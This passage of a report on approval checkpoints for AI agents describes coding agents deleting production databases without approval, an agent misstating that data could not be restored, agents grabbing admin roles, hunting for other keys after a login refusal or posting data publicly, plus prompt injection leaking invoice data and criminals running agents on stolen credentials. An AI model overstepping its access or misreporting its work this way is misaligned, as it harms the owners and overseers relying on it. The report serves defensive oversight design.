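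The last request would delete the customer database if somebody had moved it to that disk last year. The request looks safe because "staging" usually means a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. The deny rule doesn't match, because the software checks only the disk's name. A person who sees "Delete staging-old?" will probably say yes because they, too, have only the name to go on.

The prompt would be much more useful if it also showed that the live shop had written to the disk two minutes ago and that no other copy existed. The agent can check both without changing anything. If the hosting company kept deleted disks for two days, a mistaken approval would cause an outage but wouldn't destroy the data.

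### Four approvals that didn't happen

In April 2026, a coding agent made a similar mistake at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers relied on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an error that should have been contained in staging.

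PocketOS rented its database from the hosting company Railway. On Railway's website, a deletion needed confirmation and took effect only after 48 hours. But the agent sent its command through the interface meant for other software, which deleted the data immediately, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked for the deletion or approved it. Crane's post, quoted by The Daily WTF, says PocketOS didn't know that the credential the agent had found could be used to delete a database.

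PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but Railway eventually recovered all the data. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a program with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. His approval rule was only an instruction to the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the production database anyway, without giving Lemkin a chance to decide.

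According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it himself. An approval prompt that relied on the agent's own account of what it could undo might have been just as wrong, whether it overstated or understated what was reversible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and adding a planning-only mode.

Amazon had two approvals that could have prevented an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes that caused the 13-hour outage. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but users configure what it can do. Amazon also usually required a second person's approval, but employees said the engineers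 hadn't needed it in this case, according to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*. It is unclear whether anyone saw a prompt for the change that caused the outage.

Amazon blames user error and a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. It also says the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. The argument about the role is fair, but one employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". If so, a second reviewer might have been the first human to look at the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Fortune (2026) also reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a wider "trend of incidents", and that Amazon later removed the reference.

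The fourth case involved a tool with a good place for an approval built in. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's servers with Terraform, a program that sets up and removes servers. Terraform can list the changes it would make, in a step called "plan", before carrying them out in a step called "apply". Grigorev let the agent run both steps instead of going through the plan himself, according to a passage quoted in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), an online discussion of his account. The account itself, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), reports that a Terraform command run by the agent wiped the live system behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club. He later restored the database.

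In most of these cases, the harmful action didn't reach anyone who could refuse it. Such cases may be overrepresented, since an owner who clicked "yes" has less reason to publish the details. The cases also can't show that an approval prompt would have helped. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command when they saw one. Replit's separate databases and Railway's delay limit the damage even if nobody reads a prompt.

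Similar losses are still being reported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

Claude Code's automated reviewer makes a different kind of mistake. Its 17% miss rate, given earlier, comes from 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Either the employee refused the action at the time or someone flagged it afterwards.

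In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognised the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program). The agent's proposed action was a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the work on a shared server. That is one way to clean up a pull request, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In another case, the reviewer took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

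The mistake is possible because most of the reviewer's block rules aren't absolute. The reviewer checks an action against them, then considers exceptions and the user's intent. Without that flexibility, users couldn't have the agent do anything drastic when they wanted to. But the reviewer has to infer from a few words whether the user agreed to this method, on these files, at this scale.

Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits. For a few kinds of action, mainly sending private data outside, it now uses rules that the user's consent can't override. To go ahead with a blocked action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

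As with other vague requests, the user could often settle the matter in seconds if the question named the changes about to be overwritten.

The 52 cases can't show whether people are better at this overall. Some were included because an employee had refused them, so people were certain to have caught some of the cases. The test also doesn't measure how many similar actions employees approved without noticing.

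Even explicit consent may not cover everything a command does. Wu and colleagues describe two commands that were exactly what the user had requested and that auto mode allowed in their tests. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced the program's source code with a comment. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. Caper, their system for trying out a command on a copy first, revealed both side effects. The agent then found a safe way to finish each task, in the second case by backing up the database and running only the update. The trial run added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

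Scale can make harm easier to recognise. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its jobs. It had also queued deletions that would have interrupted AI training on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another session, auto mode detected that Claude had chosen a role with full administrative control when an employee had asked for read-only access to billing information.

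A person could have caught either action by reading one accurate sentence about it. Anthropic picked these examples to illustrate auto mode's successes, so they don't indicate how often it stops actions of this size.

### When harmless steps add up

Sometimes the action an approver reviews is harmless by itself. For example, an agent might delete old backups on Monday to save space, then restructure the database on Tuesday. Deleting the backups seems tolerable because the database is intact, and the restructuring seems safe because people assume there is a backup. If the restructuring goes wrong, the data is lost, even though each approval looked reasonable.

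*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the approver can't see the problem without knowing where the contents came from.

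The November 2026 study tested how much of this history an approval prompt should show. It included two prompts besides the two compared in the previous section, and 20 volunteers saw each version. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
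| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two groups had the same information. In the invoice example, the log showed that the agent had selected raw rows, but volunteers had to connect this with the attachment themselves. In the consequence version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The sentence didn't label this a violation, so volunteers still had to compare it with the user's restriction.

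Organising the facts this way may have helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that it did. After statistical adjustment, volunteers approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence version than with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence version made no difference in cases that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version. That may be because one sentence is too short to explain how a file passed through four others.

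The study also assumed that the consequence statements were correct, but in practice software has to produce them. The researchers built a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's description, and tracks which files derive from which. In a separate test on 120 harmful actions, the monitor raised an alert for 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six.

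They then let the monitor block actions without human involvement, including actions it lacked evidence about. With one small AI model as the agent, something unauthorised happened in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. Completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Results were similar with a second model.

These results depended on complete records. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69, and the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Many companies' tools would leave similar gaps in their records.

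The researchers suggest letting software handle the cases it can decide and sending people the ones with missing evidence. People would then get fewer prompts, but each would be harder to answer. Huang and Zhou suggest limiting the total damage an agent can do by restricting its network access, spending and speed. A cap on deletions would stop an agent that removed thousands of files one at a time, but it wouldn't help with the missing backup, where only two actions did the damage.

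### Where the approval belongs

Requiring approval before a change is most likely to work if approval prompts are rare, the approver can recognise the harm from what they see, and the decision comes before the irreversible step. The rules described above don't guarantee that prompts will be rare. Waghmare and Sufi applied several sets of rules to recordings of agents at work and counted how often each set would have prompted a person for approval. They also looked at 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action.

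| Rule | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions sent for approval (of 29) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also consider what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

Asking about every change works out to about 1.6 prompts per run, but these runs averaged only seven tool calls. At the same rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls would produce more than 200 prompts. Asking only about severe actions would have cut the number of prompts by 43%, but it would have missed half of the harmful actions that the broader rule caught.

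Taking earlier steps into account looks more efficient, catching 11 more harmful actions with nine more approval prompts. However, all 11 were caught only because visiting a web page was treated as a possible way to leak data, and the recordings came from one older model. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused any of the actions.

A company can reduce prompts without reducing coverage by making more actions reversible. The agent can work on a copy of the data, or the system can hold deletions for a few days, so that a person approves only the final replacement or permanent removal. Saving a copy before each eligible file change removed only one of the 1,904 prompts in the harmless recordings, because few actions qualified. To cut prompts substantially, a company would have to change how its main systems handle deletions and updates, as Railway did.

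The approval also has to come late enough for the agent to describe exactly what it will do. Terraform's two steps work well for this, because the plan can list the servers the next command would remove. The hackers' approval before a break-in came slightly too late, after the agent had already tested the way in.

Railway waits 48 hours after a deletion command before making the deletion permanent, so the owner can still refuse by cancelling it. This works only if someone notices in time, which is likely when a live database disappears and much less likely with an old archive. It also works only for things that stay within the company's control, since a delay after the fact cannot retrieve a document that an outsider has already read.

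## Approving the use of passwords, keys and other credentials

Choosing which credentials an agent gets is a strong control because it limits what the agent can do, and because a person can make that choice before the agent proposes any action. But most credentials keep working after the task is done, and many work for anyone who has a copy, so a person who approves one often permits more than they realize.

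### Three decisions about a credential

Approving a credential can mean issuing a new one, letting an agent use one it was given, or letting it use one it came across while working.

| Decision | Example | What the approver needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue a credential | Create a key that can read billing records | What the key allows, who will hold it and when it expires |
| Let the agent use one it was given | Log in to the billing system with that key | Whether this use belongs to the task |
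| Let the agent use one it found | Try a key from a colleague's settings file | Whose key it is, why they created it and what else it opens |

The billing case at Anthropic, in which Claude chose full administrative control instead of read-only access, involved a decision about issuing credentials. A read-only role would have been enough to look at invoices, but the role Claude chose also allowed its holder to delete servers and create more administrators. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice, but an agent trying to finish a task may favour a broad role because it avoids "permission denied" errors.

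Catching the mismatch was easier than most of the automated reviewer's work because the request was specific. Ordinary software could catch some mismatches by rejecting any role that can make changes when the request contains "read-only". A person might do worse if the prompt showed only the role's name, which doesn't list everything the role allows.

Credentials that an agent finds on its own call for more judgement. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task. The error was in effect a refusal, but the agent began searching settings and configuration files for other keys without asking for permission. Anthropic's reviewer blocks such searches because the keys might belong to a different task.

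It isn't always clear whether an agent was given a credential or found it. A program's settings file often contains a database password, and a user who asks an agent to test the program probably expects it to use that password. If the file also contains the password for the live database, the user probably doesn't expect the agent to use that one. Anthropic makes an exception for "standard credential flows", but the reviewer still has to work out which flows are standard.

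Asking the user to approve the use of a credential wouldn't always be enough. PocketOS didn't know what its agent could do with the credential it found, so a prompt would have helped only if it had listed what the credential allowed.

Agents can also spread existing credentials. Another entry in Anthropic's log describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, to an internal computing cluster. A token is a string of characters that a system accepts in place of a password. Copying one to a shared machine can have much the same effect as issuing a token to everyone who can read files there.

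### One approval, thousands of actions

When someone connects an AI tool to a work account, a consent screen usually lists the permissions the tool requests, such as reading email or editing documents. If the person agrees, the tool receives a token that lets it keep using the account without further approval.

The number of actions that one such approval can cover is easy to work out:

**actions covered = actions per hour × hours the credential lasts**

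A tool that uses its token 200 times a day will use it 73,000 times in a year. Even if the token expires after one hour, an agent that makes two requests per second can use it 7,200 times. The approver therefore has to limit what each request can do as well as how long the token lasts.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an employee of Vercel, a website hosting company, gave this kind of approval when they signed up for Context.ai's AI office tool with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context.ai discovered that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder had probably taken some users' tokens and appears to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which companies use for email and documents.

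The intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into internal systems (Vercel, 2026). These held settings in which Vercel's customers had stored keys and passwords for other services. Customers could mark a setting as "sensitive" so that nobody could read it later, but the intruder could read the unmarked ones. One employee's consent thus helped expose the keys and passwords of customers who had no part in the decision.

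Vercel stresses that the incident began with the break-in at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both are probably right. The employee was approving access to company data on Vercel's behalf, and Vercel could have reserved that decision for an administrator. An administrator might also have clicked "Allow All", but would have had the authority to decide.

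In *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem*, Arcade blames the practice of letting outside companies store many users' broad, long-lived tokens on their servers. Arcade sells security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the two companies' accounts support it.

Withdrawing an approval can also be harder than giving it. Context.ai closed the affected systems in March but learned of the likely token theft only in April, partly from Vercel. Closing a service doesn't by itself cancel copies of its tokens, which other systems may keep accepting until the tokens expire or someone revokes them. Vercel similarly warned its own customers to replace stolen secrets before deleting a project, because the secrets might still open other systems after the project was gone.

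### A stolen credential keeps its owner's approvals

Many companies use a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA) that asks employees to confirm a sign-in on their phones after they enter a password. After they confirm, the system issues a session token so that it doesn't have to ask again for every page. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* lists cases in which attackers stole such tokens and reused them "with the MFA check completed". The system didn't ask the attackers for approval because the real employees had already given it, so under the checkpoint formula, the sign-in prompt had zero coverage of the attackers' actions.

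Agents let thieves exploit this much faster. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several criminal groups it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. In one, they went from a single developer's token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The developer's employer had presumably approved the token for programming work.

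In a separate attack, another affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work. It broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It then obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Most of these tokens were presumably issued when an employee signed in properly.

The attackers don't seem to have approved each use of a credential either. According to Anthropic, the operators often gave the AI a general goal, such as using an organisation's credential, and let it examine the system and work until it finished. Many didn't understand the systems they were in. The GTG-1002 operators, by contrast, authorised at least some uses of stolen credentials themselves. Criminals seeking as much data as possible from many companies have less reason to be selective than spies trying to remain inside one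 ministry.

Replacing a stolen credential may not end the intrusion. GTG-50014's affiliates created new keys in victims' accounts to keep their access. Permission to create credentials is therefore especially dangerous to give to an employee, an outside tool or an agent. Unlike a credential that can only read files, one that can create other credentials may let a thief keep access after the victim has discovered the theft.

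### Attacks that ran on the victims' AI accounts

Companies that build AI into their products access the model with an API key, a credential that identifies the customer and determines who pays. According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key can sell it, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide their identity behind the owner's.

GTG-50014's affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group described earlier, took an AI vendor's keys and automatically switched its own agents to them. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist ran the month-long campaign entirely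 on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

Stolen keys weaken the AI provider's ability to refuse requests and close accounts, a checkpoint that doesn't depend on the attacker. The provider judges suspicious activity partly by who the customer is. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a customer the provider has already accepted, and they are mixed in with that customer's ordinary traffic. If the provider disables the key, it also interrupts the victim's service.

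Anthropic eventually identified all three operations, so using stolen keys did not hide the attackers completely. It also emphasises that the attackers took the keys from its customers and never got into its own systems. How customers handle their keys therefore matters more, and Anthropic advises them to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems.

### Approving a sign-in that someone else started

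A thief who has only a password may still need the account's owner to approve a prompt, and the owner should refuse any sign-in they didn't start. Cisco Talos reported on 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024, using data from Duo, Cisco's sign-in product. Users accepted 5% of the fraudulent prompts.

Fatigue explains only some of the acceptances in what security professionals call fatigue attacks. Most people who accepted had received between one and five prompts, and very few had received 20 to 50. The fraudulent prompts peaked between 8 and 9 am on the US east coast, when many employees were signing in anyway. Some of them probably thought the prompt came from their own sign-in.

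Microsoft found a lower rate for single requests. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Even that is too many for a large company. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of approving, the chance that at least one does is

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

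At 5%, it is over 99%. This helps explain how such a small acceptance rate fits with another Cisco Talos figure, that users accepting fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the security incidents its team handled in the first quarter of 2024.

People still did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This may be partly because someone who gets an unexpected sign-in prompt only needs to know whether they are signing in. They can also refuse by doing nothing, because Duo's prompts expire after 60 seconds. Someone supervising an agent expects to be interrupted, has to work out what a command will do, and usually can't continue until they answer.

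A laboratory study shows how much of the difference may come from expecting the prompt. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), 65 people each signed in to a test account 24 times. Every time, the sign-in screen and the phone each showed a code, and participants were supposed to approve only if the two matched. In half of the attempts, the codes differed, to simulate an attacker's sign-in arriving when the participant expected their own.

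Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine requests and 49.6% of the fraudulent ones. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, participants could only approve or deny requests, with no code to compare, and they detected 31% of the attacks. Adding the code probably helped, but about half the attacks still succeeded.

Participants did better than guessing, although Jubur and colleagues call the detection rate close to chance. Someone who guessed would have refused about half of the genuine requests, and participants refused only 3%. Their d′ comes to about 1.9, slightly higher than that of the volunteers who saw the consequences of an agent's actions. Two short codes are easy to tell apart, so the most plausible explanation for the missed mismatches is that participants often didn't compare the codes, although 72% said they always or often checked. They took an average of eight seconds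 to respond whether or not the codes matched.

As in some of the experiments on agents' prompts, the participants had nothing of their own at stake and saw attacks far more often than people do in ordinary use.

### Number matching

Number matching requires the user to type a number from the sign-in screen into their phone. *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that users can't approve a request without access to that screen. A user who gets an unexpected prompt has no number to type, even if they are tired or distracted enough to approve it.

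Weinert reported that number matching eliminated fatigue attacks in live customer environments when Microsoft combined it with information about where the request came from and which app it was for. Microsoft was describing its own product and gave no numbers, and because it used the two measures together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the mechanism is convincing, and ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for all push notifications in its Authenticator app.

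Number matching doesn't show people who will gain access when they approve a sign-in. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* describes a campaign in which people entered a code supplied by attackers and unknowingly authorised the attackers' session. Paubox's *Device code phishing attacks up fifteenfold this year* (2026), citing Dark Reading, says researchers tracked 15 times as many attacks of this type in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, but it suggests that attackers have found a sign-in approval that people still give readily.

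Companies can't simply copy number matching for their agents, because it tests whether the approver can see where the sign-in began, and a user who started the agent's task nearly always can. A useful equivalent would make the approver supply something that differs between a harmless request and a harmful one. For example, before an agent gets permission to delete a database, the user might have to type the name of the database they want to delete. This would catch an agent that had picked the wrong database, provided the user knew the right name and didn't just copy it from the prompt.

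### Credentials for one task

A company can also limit the damage from a bad approval by making the credential less powerful. It can issue a separate credential for each task, restrict it to the systems that the task involves, and have it expire when the task should be finished. An agent preparing a monthly cost report might get a key that can only read billing records and expires after 30 minutes. If the agent misuses the key or somebody steals it, the most either can do with it is read billing records until it expires.

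Short-lived credentials would have helped in some of the cases above. A token that expired with each task would have been useless to the intruder at Context.ai unless a task was running. The attackers who took three hours to gain control of a company's cloud systems might have run out of time with a one-hour token, though they could have created another credential before it expired. Expiry also does little if whoever holds the token can renew it. The scheduled jobs that Anthropic found in the GTG-20006 operation renewed stolen tokens.

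Approving each credential takes a person much less time than approving every action. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that confirming a sign-in on a phone takes nearly eight seconds on average. At that speed, approving credentials for 40 tasks a day would take about five minutes. But reading a list of permissions takes longer than confirming one's own sign-in. If each approval took 33 seconds, as decisions did for the volunteers who saw an action's consequences, approving credentials for the 40 tasks would take 22 minutes.

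A company can save most of that time by having software issue credentials that fit rules an administrator has approved, such as "billing reports get read-only access for 30 minutes". A person would then see only the exceptions, which would have included Claude's request for an administrator role.

The large cloud providers have offered temporary credentials with restricted permissions since long before companies began using agents. It is unclear how many agents get them, and the PocketOS and Vercel incidents both involved credentials that allowed far more access than the work required.

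### An identity for the agent

Many agents work under their user's identity, so they get all of the user's access, and the logs record their actions as the user's. With a delegated identity, the credential names both the agent and the person it is acting for. Systems can then give the agent only part of that person's access, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

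This would also help investigators see whether an employee or an agent had deleted a file, but not whether the employee had wanted it deleted. To show that, the credential or an accompanying record has to state what the employee approved.

Companies can already give an agent its own account and limit what it can do, but they don't yet have an agreed way to prove to one another whom an agent represents. Andrew Shikiar argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still has to establish open standards for this. He runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, so the argument serves the group's interests, but it indicates that the work was unfinished in September 2026.

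### Payment mandates

Spending is the easiest thing to limit because a purchase has an amount and a payee. A payment mandate records what a person has allowed an agent to buy. The person might approve up to $220, payable once to a named airline before Friday. A digital signature ties the approval to those terms, so changing the amount or payee later makes the signature invalid. If the agent tries to spend $2,200 or pay somebody else, the payment system can refuse without asking the person again.

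An ordinary saved card works more like a broad credential, because an agent with the card details can attempt any purchase up to the card's limit. With a mandate, the person decides at a point where they can judge the choice, since most people know how much they want to pay for a flight. Software then applies that decision every time, so no one has to stay alert.

The person still has to read the mandate before signing it. An agent could also pay the right airline and stay within its limit but book the wrong date. Badly chosen limits can bring back the original problem. A mandate for "any shop, any time this year" would be little better than handing over the card. If a mandate allows $200 per purchase but sets no total, 50 purchases could cost $10,000.

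Agents were already buying things in 2026. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and that Meta reported average purchases of over $200 through its Muse agent. Ways of proving consent were less advanced. In October, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that EMVCo, a card payment standards body, was still developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to find out what the customer had authorised. These companies don't routinely exchange that information today.

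There may never be a single standard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies were working to make their protocols compatible. Compatibility matters for control because a limit protects the customer only if the company that processes the payment can read it.

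Banks also need a way to check the approval afterwards. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the payments company FIS asks who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it. If a customer disputes a $900 purchase and the bank can see only that the card details were correct, it can't tell whether the customer agreed to $900, to $90, or to nothing.

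## Approving what data leaves

Software can check the recipient and size of a data transfer in advance, just as it can check the recipient and amount of a payment. The checkpoint has to work before the data leaves because, unlike many payments, a disclosure can't be reversed.

Fixed rules are good at checking where data is going but much worse at judging whether particular contents should go there, which often depends on things only a person knows. People can also miss contents that shouldn't be sent, especially when an agent has already written a polished message for them to approve.

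Suppose a shop's agent has to send the March sales total to the shop's accountant. A careful approval would specify what the agent may send (the total, not the customer list), to whom, how much (one figure) and for how long (one message, not a link to a folder that stays open all year). The prompt "Send file to accountant?" specifies only the recipient.

Legitimate work probably doesn't often require sending data to a new recipient, though there seems to be no published count. The closest figures are in OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates the company's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Many actions that leave the sandbox are ordinary network requests or short scripts, so only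 some of the 720 would involve new recipients. A person asked to approve all 720 would soon stop reading the requests, but might keep reading them if asked only about new recipients.

### Limiting where an agent can send data

The simplest limit is to give the agent no network access, which is the default for Codex according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Agents that need the network can instead get a list of permitted destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a list that typically covers little more than the AI model and the gateway that handles the agent's requests. For tasks that need wider access, it recommends sending the traffic through software that inspects it and having the request trigger an approval. The strict test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026) uses a longer list, with 205 entries that developers commonly need, and blocks everything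 else.

For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. For example, it blocks Pastebin, where anyone can post text publicly.

A list of trusted sites doesn't prevent every data leak. If it includes a site where anyone can open an account, the agent may be able to send data to a stranger's account there. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a trusted site can also redirect the agent elsewhere, and that strict lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Even opening a web page can leak data, because the address the agent requests may contain private information.

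OpenAI checks the whole address. Its agents automatically load only addresses that a separate web crawler has already found in public. Since the crawler has no access to users' conversations, an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. In some cases, OpenAI also shows the user the information that the agent would send, which is much easier to judge than an unfamiliar address.

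Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing then uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Users lose features including live web access, Agent Mode and file downloads. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because no AI system decides what to let through, so an attacker can't persuade one to release data. He also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attempt to steal data.

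### When the approved destination fails

In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Either site would have put the report online. A person who saw "Upload report?" a second time might have taken it for a retry and approved it. Software only had to detect that the new site was outside the company, which didn't require understanding the report.

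In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent prepared to post a script on a public site to get help with debugging. Auto mode now treats such sites as external unless the user names one as trusted.

Sometimes it is harder to tell who will see the data. The same upload command can be routine if a code repository is private and a leak if it is public. By default, auto mode trusts only the project's folder and the repositories already connected to it. According to Anthropic's announcement, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

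Anthropic's documentation describes a weaker check. The reviewer treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository and finds that it is public, the reviewer doesn't see that result and gets the information only if the user also states it. Even for a private repository, the rules allow confidential code but not passwords or personal data.

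### Transfers that consent can't unlock

A user's consent can't override auto mode's rule against sending private data outside, but a person still decides in the settings what counts as "outside". Adding a storage service to the trusted list makes it an acceptable destination in every later session. An administrator can think about that decision without an agent waiting for an answer, though a mistake will affect far more than one transfer. The never-approve rules are also easy to lose. If a company writes a custom list and leaves out the entry that imports the defaults, the software discards the built-in rule against leaks, even if the company meant to strengthen the protection.

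The setting mentioned earlier that requires a person to approve code uploads can also miss some of them. The example rule in Anthropic's documentation matches commands that begin with particular words, so an upload command written differently won't trigger the approval prompt. The automated reviewer still checks that command, but a person reviews fewer uploads than the rule suggests.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes that a session that has combined private data with untrusted material should lose the ability to publish anything. Some legitimate work would need an exception. For example, a company that wants to release private code would need the owner's approval each time, or a trusted process that cleans the code and passes it to a separate session. Asking the owner is a good use of a person's attention because such releases are rare and the owner knows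 whether the company meant the code to be public.

### The test on 1,000 leaks

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 1,000 artificial leaks, many of them disguised. The leaks included sending sensitive data to websites, uploading code to untrusted servers and putting passwords in web addresses. The table shows the results alongside the false-alarm rates reported earlier, converted to counts.

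| | Leaks missed, of 1,000 | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 18 (1.8%) | 850 (8.5%) |
| Both stages | 57 (5.7%) | 40 (0.4%) |

In this test, the second stage let through 39 leaks that the first stage would have blocked, but it prevents 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions.

Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how common leaks are and how much harm they do. If one action in 10,000 is a leak, the second stage lets through one extra leak for roughly every 21,000 false alarms it prevents. Reviewing those false alarms at 30 seconds each would take a person about 175 hours. Most companies would accept the leak of a draft blog post to save that much time, but a hospital shouldn't accept the leak of its patient records.

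A company could instead use the stricter first stage alone for outgoing transfers and keep both stages for everything else. Most of the false alarms may not have involved data leaving. Anthropic hasn't published how many did, so it's unknown how many false alarms this arrangement would produce.

The full system missed a much larger share (17%) of the real cases in which agents had overstepped. Leaks may be easier to recognise because sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. However, the comparison is imperfect because the leaks were artificial and there were few real cases.

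OpenAI found a similar gap. Its reviewer refused 99.3% of the artificial cases where hostile instructions led the agent to try to steal secrets, upload data externally or run untrusted code. It refused 90.3% of the artificial cases where the agent overstepped on its own, including by trying to send data the user hadn't meant to share.

A reviewer probably catches more leaks when it knows more about where the data is going. After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic gave its reviewer more information, including whether repositories were public, and added rules about handling data. On new attacks, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. These figures include attacks involving dangers other than leaks.

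### The right recipient and the wrong contents

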